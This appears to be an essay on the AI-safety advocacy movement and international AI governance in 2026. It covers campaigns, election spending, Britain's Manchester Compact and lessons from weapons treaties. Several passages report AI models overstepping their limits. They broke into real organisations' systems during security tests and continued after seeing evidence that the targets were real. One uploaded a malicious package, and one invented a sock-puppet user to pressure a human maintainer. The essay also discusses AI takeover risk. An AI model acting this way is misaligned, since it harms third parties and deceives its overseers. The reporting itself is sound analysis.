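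By autumn 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI until sufficient safeguards exist. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said in September (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit building or running superintelligent systems. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan 2026) describes a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers urging the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill and to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers. The government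 answered that the bill was not the right approach, and a backbench MP's bill rarely becomes law without government support.

### Small crowds and a wider coalition

ControlAI, the British campaign group that published the letter to Burnham, had spent the previous two years persuading legislators one at a time. Its *Superintelligent AI* argues that top experts rank the danger alongside nuclear war and that prohibition can prevent it. By December 2025, ControlAI had persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support a milder call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

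PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, uses street protests and letters to politicians to demand an international halt to advanced AI development. Its protests and those of similar groups have usually been small, unlike those of the nuclear freeze movement, which filled Central Park. About two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

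Organisers then looked for partners with more members. The National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October 2026 was supported by National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and groups devoted to AI risk, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Its message was that the people, not the heads of technology companies, should decide the future of AI, which could appeal to people angry about jobs or electricity bills as well as extinction. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that protesters also gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters that day.

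### Money in the midterms

American advocates also began spending money to support candidates. Super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a campaign, were active on both sides of the AI regulation debate in the November 2026 elections. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation.

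| Network | Main donors | What it wants | Competitive races in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | One light federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three, by Gage's count |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its staff | Binding rules for the leading developers, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
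| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make taking AI-industry money a liability for politicians | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said afterwards, "We showed our might." The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, so a group that backed Democrats or attacked Republicans would have done well whatever it said about AI. Public First spent on both parties, so it provides a rough test. Its results mostly followed party lines, which suggests that the Democratic wave mattered more than the money. The often repeated score of 11 wins out of 11 for the groups in the last row also counts the defeat of Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, twice.

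The result may matter more for who now sits in Congress. Wiener won the San Francisco seat of Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide most people's votes. He thought strong legislation had still become much more likely, because the Democrats need to compromise less and legislators will fear the industry's money less. He expects a law in early 2027 that requires testing, and official approval for the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it.

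Voters were clearest about data centres. Of 41 local ballot measures on them, all but one went against the industry, as Merchant (2026) also reported in *A generative election*. People who vote against a data centre because of noise, water or electricity prices have not endorsed the argument about losing control of AI. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two subjects, so the poll cannot show how many had catastrophic risk in mind.

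### Christiano's warning and the Manchester Compact

The week after the elections, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. He had helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, had worked on safety at OpenAI, and in 2024 had become head of AI safety at the American government's institute. He opened by saying "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would control events, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the American military. He thought many people would probably die.

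Christiano gave one of the year's most alarming warnings just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a role that gave him formal responsibility for an AI company. In a podcast a few days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also asked companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought would take months. He argued that a company whose methods leak cannot later slow down for safety without letting a rival use them to race ahead. He said that he spoke as a private citizen and that few people in the industry shared his view.

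On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows today's safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

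Burnham proposed that the G20 agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
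- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to draft standards for other governments to discuss. The compact is still a proposal, and it is unclear from the announcement whether it would be binding. The compact's third guardrail, independent checks, would go beyond the promises companies made in Seoul if governments could enforce it.

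### Where the routes helped and hindered each other

The British case shows how the two routes can work together. In September ControlAI's signatories asked Burnham for a ban and for action through the G20. He rejected the ban, but eleven weeks later he made AI the top priority for the G20. The campaigners had made the subject politically safe across parties, and a government institute, which was unlikely to sign a petition, supplied the cautious, official statement of the danger that he relied on. But there were other causes. Burnham blamed AI for helping a cyberattack that had taken Britain's pensions ministry offline the week before, and he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since Britain was due to lead the G20 anyway, he might have made a similar proposal without any campaign.

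People with inside access also pass evidence to those outside. In Toronto, Christiano described a test that the British institute had run on Anthropic's Claude. The AI agent published malicious code to complete its task, and when a human maintainer got in the way, it invented another user to argue on its behalf, according to Field (2026), *‘Sock puppets’*. A campaign group could not have produced that example, because it has no access to the models.

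The routes also hinder each other. The institutes test models with the companies' cooperation, so their staff have reason to keep their distance from people who picket those companies. Campaigners tend to drop the experts' caveats. A petition for the Sanders bill, Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, cites top AI scientists who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 percent. Some do, but the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent. Exaggerated numbers did the landmine campaign little damage, but campaigners warning of a future risk have less other evidence to rely on if an opponent discredits their number.

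### What experiments show about messages and protest

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe change what people worry about in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines about AI destroying humanity, about its present harms, such as bias and false information, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

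The experiments show that a headline can move opinion in the direction campaigners want, but they measured opinion just after people read the headline. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts or whether it survives an opponent's reply. In the American experiment on the nuclear ban, a single opposing argument cut support sharply.

The better experiments on protest tactics are about movements other than AI risk. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that people supported a movement less after reading that its members had blocked roads or damaged property. The six experiments covered causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Readers thought the protesters were immoral and felt they had little in common with them. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments, with 2,772 people, on movements with more than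 one faction. When a radical group used extreme tactics, support for the moderate group in the same movement rose because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison.

If both findings carry over to AI, a blockade of OpenAI's offices would damage the group that organised it and might help a group that was asking for audits. Any benefit to the second group depends on whether the public can tell the two apart. The experimenters had just explained the factions to the participants, but most people know far less about the factions in AI safety. Neither study measured the effect on ministers.

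### Did the campaigns backfire?

Critics have accused the advocates of giving AI companies free publicity. They argue that warning that a product might end the world makes it seem powerful, which attracts investors. The heads of three companies did sign the extinction statement, and all three companies were founded partly out of concern about safety. But investors were already interested, as Microsoft had announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, four months before the statement. Advocates answer that Hinton gave up a job at Google to warn about AI, and that many signatories had no product to sell.

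A related charge is that companies wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government license powerful models. That October, the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun accused large companies of stirring up fear to win such rules. The companies' later behaviour counts against this charge, since OpenAI and Google fought SB 1047 and Brockman's money supported candidates who would override state laws. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 also exempted small developers. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* accuses the industry of inconsistent promises, because companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023.

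Anthropic is a harder case. It endorsed SB 53 and gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, while Brockman financed the other side, so the election contest was partly between two competing AI companies. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and also expect to cope with it better than its rivals. Advocates who take its money can reasonably say that the rules would bind Anthropic too, but the public will find it harder to see these advocates as independent experts.

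Critics were already objecting that a focus on catastrophic risk pushes present harms aside before the campaigns began. When Sunak held his summit, more than a hundred trade unions and civil society groups called it a missed opportunity because it left out workers and concentrated on speculative dangers. The AI Now Institute (2025) describes artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a person can, as "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that the idea mostly serves AI companies by letting them claim priority over every other goal.

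The evidence on public opinion goes against the displacement theory, and so does some of the evidence on legislation. In the thirty days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on AI, on subjects such as faked images. Displacement may still have happened in places that neither kind of evidence covers, such as summit agendas or foundation budgets. Since the moratorium vote, advocates on catastrophic risk have mostly depended on allies who care about children, jobs and power bills, more than those allies have depended on them. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* urges campaigners to build on those issues. Such allies bring votes, but they may be satisfied with a law that doesn't address superintelligence.

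The advocates have provoked organised opposition. Leading the Future started in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the ban on state laws, to block state rules and punish legislators who push them (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 grassroots supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on advertisements to find them, according to Transformer. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in a single quarter of 2025, over five times as much as Anthropic. The industry would probably have spent most of that money against any serious regulation. Advocates can also point out that the money achieved little in the November midterms, and that by then bipartisan hostility had made the industry's super PACs change their tactics (Sledge 2026, *AI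 Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The partisan reaction is a more lasting danger, because a law that only Democrats want could be repealed as easily as Biden's order was revoked. Vance's speech in Paris and Trump's reversal of that order made safety look like a Democratic cause in 2025, though many Republicans, including Bannon and Blackburn, also distrust the industry. The conservative blogger Leslie Eastman dismissed the September protests as an artificial panic in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026). Public First spent heavily to keep both parties involved, but most of the Republicans it backed then lost.

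### Results on the five levels

| Level | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agenda | Strong. Catastrophic risk has reached summits, legislatures and the plans for the G20 |
| Text | Partial. The European Union, California and New York have laws, but there is no treaty and no government has begun negotiating a ban |
| Membership | Weak. The Bletchley and Seoul texts have wide support but bind nobody |
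| Behaviour | Mixed. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities and publish safety plans, but none has stopped building stronger ones |
| Harm averted | Unknown |

The high score for agenda-setting overstates the campaigns' influence, because AI systems that prove famous theorems and break into real companies' servers would have alarmed governments without any campaign. The advocates' contribution is easiest to see in the wording and the institutions. By the time ministers became frightened, draft laws and the testing institute that could advise them already existed.

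Behaviour is the hardest level to judge. Some companies tested for dangerous abilities before any law required it, partly because members of the AI safety community worked there. The Seoul promises spread the practice to less interested companies, and SB 53 made companies' safety plans public. But a company can publish a careful plan and follow it while training a more powerful model every few months, and signatories of the 2023 pause letter had asked for a pause in such training.

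## Whether the conditions behind the weapons bans hold for AI

The landmine campaign took five years to get its treaty, and advocates have campaigned publicly on catastrophic AI risk for less than four, so the lack of an AI treaty is not yet strong evidence that they will fail. Research on why earlier campaigns and agreements succeeded is a better guide to whether they will get one.

### What campaigners need

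Krause named conditions that favour campaigners, such as policymakers' uncertainty and partnerships with states. Krause also named three obstacles, which are vague goals, a lack of engagement by states, and "policy stovepipes", where departments each handle part of a problem without talking to the others.

The conditions that favoured the weapons bans also hold for AI. Ministers are unsure what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two. Campaigners have reframed what looked like an industrial policy issue as a question of survival. They have money to spend on elections, and the British government has taken up part of their agenda.

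AI advocates also face obstacles. They variously ask for safety plans, audits, a pause, red lines or a ban on superintelligence, whereas the landmine campaign asked only for a total ban. In addition, no institution clearly has responsibility for the subject. Diplomats dropped AI from their review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and Shaw and colleagues warn that nuclear and biological dangers can be overlooked in the broad agenda of AI summits.

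Krause called his assessment preliminary and left open whether such campaigns had made people safer. ICAN met most of his conditions and got a treaty, but the nuclear powers did not join it. His conditions are therefore more useful for predicting whether campaigners will get a hearing than whether the owners of a technology will give anything up.

Studies of famous campaigns also leave out the ones that never started. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, the political scientist Carpenter (2011) pointed out that campaigners had ignored at least as many comparable weapons as they had got banned. She attributed this to a few well-connected organisations deciding which causes the others take up. On the blog Duck of Minerva, she gave autonomous weapons as an example. Academics had been calling for a norm against them since 2004, but the main disarmament groups turned them away. "You don't need a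 norm for science fiction," one insider told her. Then the president of the Red Cross raised the subject in a 2011 speech, Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and within a month nine organisations had joined the new campaign's steering committee.

*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) reports focus groups in which insiders from advocacy networks judged potential campaigns mainly by the nature of the issue and by relations within their own network. Attention also mattered before these networks existed. Rosert (2018) argues that it helps explain why the 1980 convention on conventional weapons restricted incendiary weapons but not cluster munitions, although diplomats considered both especially inhumane.

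Advocates on catastrophic AI risk faced the same objection that their concern was science fiction, but they mostly bypassed the gatekeepers because they had their own funders, organisations and famous scientists. The drawback is that few of them have negotiated a treaty, while the disarmament groups have done so three times. Carpenter's work is also a reason not to judge how serious a risk is by whether it has a campaign, since some serious risks never get one.

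### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, looked at governments instead of campaigners. They wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with support from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. They explain success by two things:

- Desirability is how horrible a weapon seems, weighed against its military value. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately or makes war more likely.
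- Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to agree.

Their summary lists 44 measures, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They rate 24 as successful, some with exceptions, 5 as mixed or partly successful, 6 as short-lived or collapsed, and 6 as failed. The outcomes of the other 3, all ancient, are unknown.

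That is a surprisingly good record for something Scharre and Lamberth call the exception in world politics. It is partly explained by the list leaving out the many weapons that nobody tried to restrict. Several of the successes, such as keeping weapons off the Moon and out of Antarctica, also required governments to give up little.

The verdicts are Scharre's own judgements, from his doctoral thesis. He rated the landmine and cluster munition bans "generally successful", although Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that a ban is hard to call successful if the weapon's makers and users don't join it. Since then, countries have left both treaties. The summary records each measure's motive and type but doesn't score its military value, clarity or any of the other factors, so readers can't test whether those factors distinguish the successes from the failures.

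Some patterns in the list do bear on AI. Three measures regulated only how armies used a weapon (submarines, landmines in 1980, and incendiary weapons), and none fully succeeded. Scharre judges that three agreements, including the 1972 missile defence treaty, collapsed as power spread beyond two blocs. Lamberth and Scharre's later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always followed. A rule on AI would probably last only as long as each side believed the other was keeping it.

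### AI beside four kinds of weapon

In this comparison, advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Many, in hospital records | Many, and duds lying in fields | Two cities and the people near test sites | Few proven cases | Few so far, and the feared catastrophe is a forecast |
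| Value to owners | Modest in most wars | Considerable | Very high | High and rising | Very high, in business and war |
| Clarity of definition | Clear | Clear after long argument | Clear | Disputed until 2026 | Poor |
| Ability to verify | Partial, without inspectors | Good, by taking the weapon apart | Good, after decades of work | Poor | Untested for computing, poor for software |
| Number of producers | Once more than 50 countries | 18 countries on the 2025 list | 9 countries | Many, and growing | A few leading companies, with many behind them |
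| Commercial stakes | Small | Moderate | Large, but only governments buy | Growing | Enormous |
| Agreement among experts | High on injuries, lower on military use | High on duds after field tests | High on the blast, low on deterrence | Low | Low on both danger and remedy |

AI may be harder to limit than nuclear weapons because no government knows how much of it would be enough. In a study of the 1940s, excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point out that a nuclear arsenal gains little strategic value once its owner can retaliate after any attack, and that AI has no obvious equivalent point. A government that already has enough warheads to retaliate can accept a limit on them.

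Simple rules work best, and a simple ban on AI is hard to define. The strategist Thomas Schelling explained why armies in the Second World War could observe "no gas" when they could not have observed "some gas". Scharre and Lamberth think "no AI" would be as vague as a pledge of "no industrialization" in the nineteenth century. "No superintelligence" is narrower, but it refers to what a system can do, which developers find out by building it. A limit on the computing used in training is precise, but it can miss a dangerous smaller model, an objection Newsom raised to SB 1047.

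The most encouraging condition for AI is that only a few companies lead the field, so fewer parties have to agree. That could change quickly, because methods spread and developers cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, once they publish them.

Surveys of AI researchers found that they disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Such disagreement need not prevent a ban. Military officers also disagreed about how useful landmines were, but they could not deny that the mines caused amputations.

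### Is visible harm arriving?

The incidents of 2026 came closest to providing that kind of evidence for AI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic began the investigation after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Meta and Google later confirmed similar break-ins by their models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

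On 9 September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the real internet. They also lacked the safeguards Anthropic builds into its public models. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

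Human error in setting up the security test can fairly account for how the incidents began, since the models did what such a test asks for. It does not explain why the models carried on once they had evidence that the targets were real, which is the behaviour the AI safety community had warned about. The faulty configuration also cannot explain a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

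The break-ins give a campaign much weaker evidence than the surgeons had. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and a compromised server does not move people the way an amputated leg does. Arguing from these cases to a catastrophe also still requires a forecast. The cyberattack that took Britain's pensions ministry offline did more visible damage, but people used AI as a tool in that attack, so it supports rules against misuse more than a ban on superintelligence.

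Access to the evidence also differs. Aid workers could survey mined villages without asking the army that had laid the mines, but outsiders need an AI company's permission to search its records. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. The company then searched 481 million and found no others. It has since agreed to let the testers at METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. Anthropic has been more open than armies were about their minefields, but the agreement was voluntary, and another company could refuse.

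A near miss can still change the rules, as the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme did for nuclear inspections. But the inspection system already existed, and governments only had to repair it. For AI, the nearest equivalents to that system are laws that require companies to report serious incidents, such as California's SB 53.

Governments have sometimes restricted a weapon before seeing what it could do, as they did with blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth think this can be easier when armies don't yet depend on the weapon. Companies and armies already depend on AI, but not on systems much more capable than today's.

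The laser ban is also hard to copy. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people, so applying it does not require predicting how the technology will develop. A similar rule about intent could forbid a government to build AI for seizing power, but it could not prevent a system from escaping control by accident.

### A technology that a billion people use

Civilians lost nothing useful when armies gave up mines, but more than a billion people use AI, and the same model may help one person with homework and another with an attack on a computer network. Scharre and Lamberth respond that governments banned poison gas and tried to limit submarines without banning chemistry or the internal combustion engine. On this view, diplomats should look for particular uses of AI to forbid, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons.

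Banning specific uses works for dangers that belong to one use, but the AI safety community is mostly worried about general ability, which no list of forbidden uses covers. AI's civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart, and it is built deeply into both the economy and the armed forces. Shaw and colleagues cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found restraint harder when a technology has these features.

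Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can reply that people could keep the models they have, because governments would stop only the training of far more capable ones. This makes the proposal easier to defend than a ban on AI, but it does not remove the commercial obstacle. Investors have paid for the systems that companies hope to build next, and patients waiting for new medicines may want those systems too. DuPont could accept limits on CFCs because it expected to sell a substitute. AI companies might accept safer versions of their own products as a substitute, but nobody has shown that a system can be both far more capable than people and reliably safe.

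### Why the leaders have to take part

Campaigners could accept a landmine treaty that the United States, Russia and China did not sign, because each country's mines add separately to the harm. If ten armies lay equal numbers of mines and eight of them stop, the number of new mines falls by 80 percent. If eight of ten AI developers stop and the two leaders continue, the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system may hardly fall. The leaders might even gain customers and staff from the eight that stopped.

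Some AI harms add up case by case, as mine casualties do. Each company that stops its model from helping with fraud or attacks makes some of them harder to carry out, as long as criminals can't switch to another model. An agreement without the leading developers could therefore still reduce misuse, but it would do little about the danger that most worries the AI safety community.

The leaders in AI are also companies, whereas treaties bind governments. Shaw and colleagues think states have lost some control over dual-use technology to private firms and are unlikely to regain it. But governments can still control firms when they want to. In 2020 the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. Governments lack the will to restrain their own companies while a rival's companies continue.

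### Counting chips instead of reading software

That wish would be stronger if governments could check on each other. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how governments did this for nuclear agreements. The strongest verification systems combined on-site inspections with satellites, intelligence or networks of sensors, and had no known major failures. Earlier and weaker systems failed, usually because inspectors visited only the sites a government had declared.

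Baker then considered rules on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips. Software can be copied and hidden, but chips on this scale fill large buildings. In his scheme, mechanisms on the chips would record what inspectors need to know without revealing the model or its data. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had tampered with them. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had overcome:

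- Companies and armies would fear spying, but Washington and Moscow had agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
- Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but by his rough estimate no more than the nuclear inspections that governments already accept.
- Diplomats would lack precedents, so they should start with a small system and extend it. The superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

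The argument is sound within its limits, but most of the effort would go into the preparations. Chip mechanisms of this kind still needed research when he wrote. The good nuclear record is also based on only a few known attempts to cheat, and it would not include undetected violations.

Critics have identified weaknesses in the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Once a developer releases or loses a trained model, controls on chips cannot bring it back. Scharre and Lamberth note that training becomes more efficient over time, so a fixed limit on computing permits more capable models each year. Export limits can also push a rival to build its own chip industry, beyond the reach of later controls. Inspecting the software directly would be harder still, because updates pose the same problem as they do for drones.

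These objections rule out perfect verification, which the nuclear treaties never had either. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a secret project that took years and thousands of chips, but not if better methods cut that to months and a few hundred chips. Verification is therefore more promising for a limit agreed soon than for one agreed after such methods have spread.

### A ban without the great powers, or an accord between rivals

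The nuclear case offers two models for AI. In one, which ICAN followed, willing states write a strict treaty and hope that stigma will influence the rest. In the other, experts prepare the terms of a deal that rival powers then sign.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that most analysts of an "IAEA for AI", an inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one, stress its limits because AI is software, it changes faster than institutions do, private companies lead it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger. Hatz still defends the analogy, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. This supports using the analogy as a way of thinking, but it gives no reason to expect a nuclear-style treaty to work. She also included only works that use a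 nuclear case to make recommendations, so writers who find the comparison useless were unlikely to be included.

The case for an accord between rivals is that AI has few leading developers, and even one outside the agreement may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The nuclear record offers some support. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, but today nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason; alliances and export controls also helped.

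Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, explain why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in the American lead. By the time of the NPT, each superpower could destroy the other, and both benefited by keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

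AI experts lack an account of why rivals would hold back, which American strategists had before the missile defence treaty. The nearest candidate in Hatz's review is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Under this scheme, rivals would refrain from racing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centres. Both governments would need to notice a dangerous project in time and damage it without starting a war, and neither ability has been tested. Another difficulty is that the scheme requires a government to strike first based on a forecast, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

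A ban by willing states has precedent, since three campaigns have already won such treaties. AI companies are also more exposed to a ban than makers of warheads, because they sell to people and firms in many of the countries that might join. Those countries could close their markets to developers that broke the ban. The European Union's AI Act already makes access to its large market conditional on following its rules.

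An AI ban would have the same weakness as the nuclear treaty. Members could refuse to buy a forbidden system but could not stop an American or Chinese company from building it, and an army would not mind losing foreign customers. The ban would put the most pressure on companies that care about their reputation and the least on secret government projects.

The two models can be pursued together. States without leading developers could agree on definitions and incident reporting while experts from the leading countries work on verification. The Asilomar group of AI and weapons specialists, which holds its second conference in April 2027 with the UN's disarmament research institute, is trying to do the experts' part.
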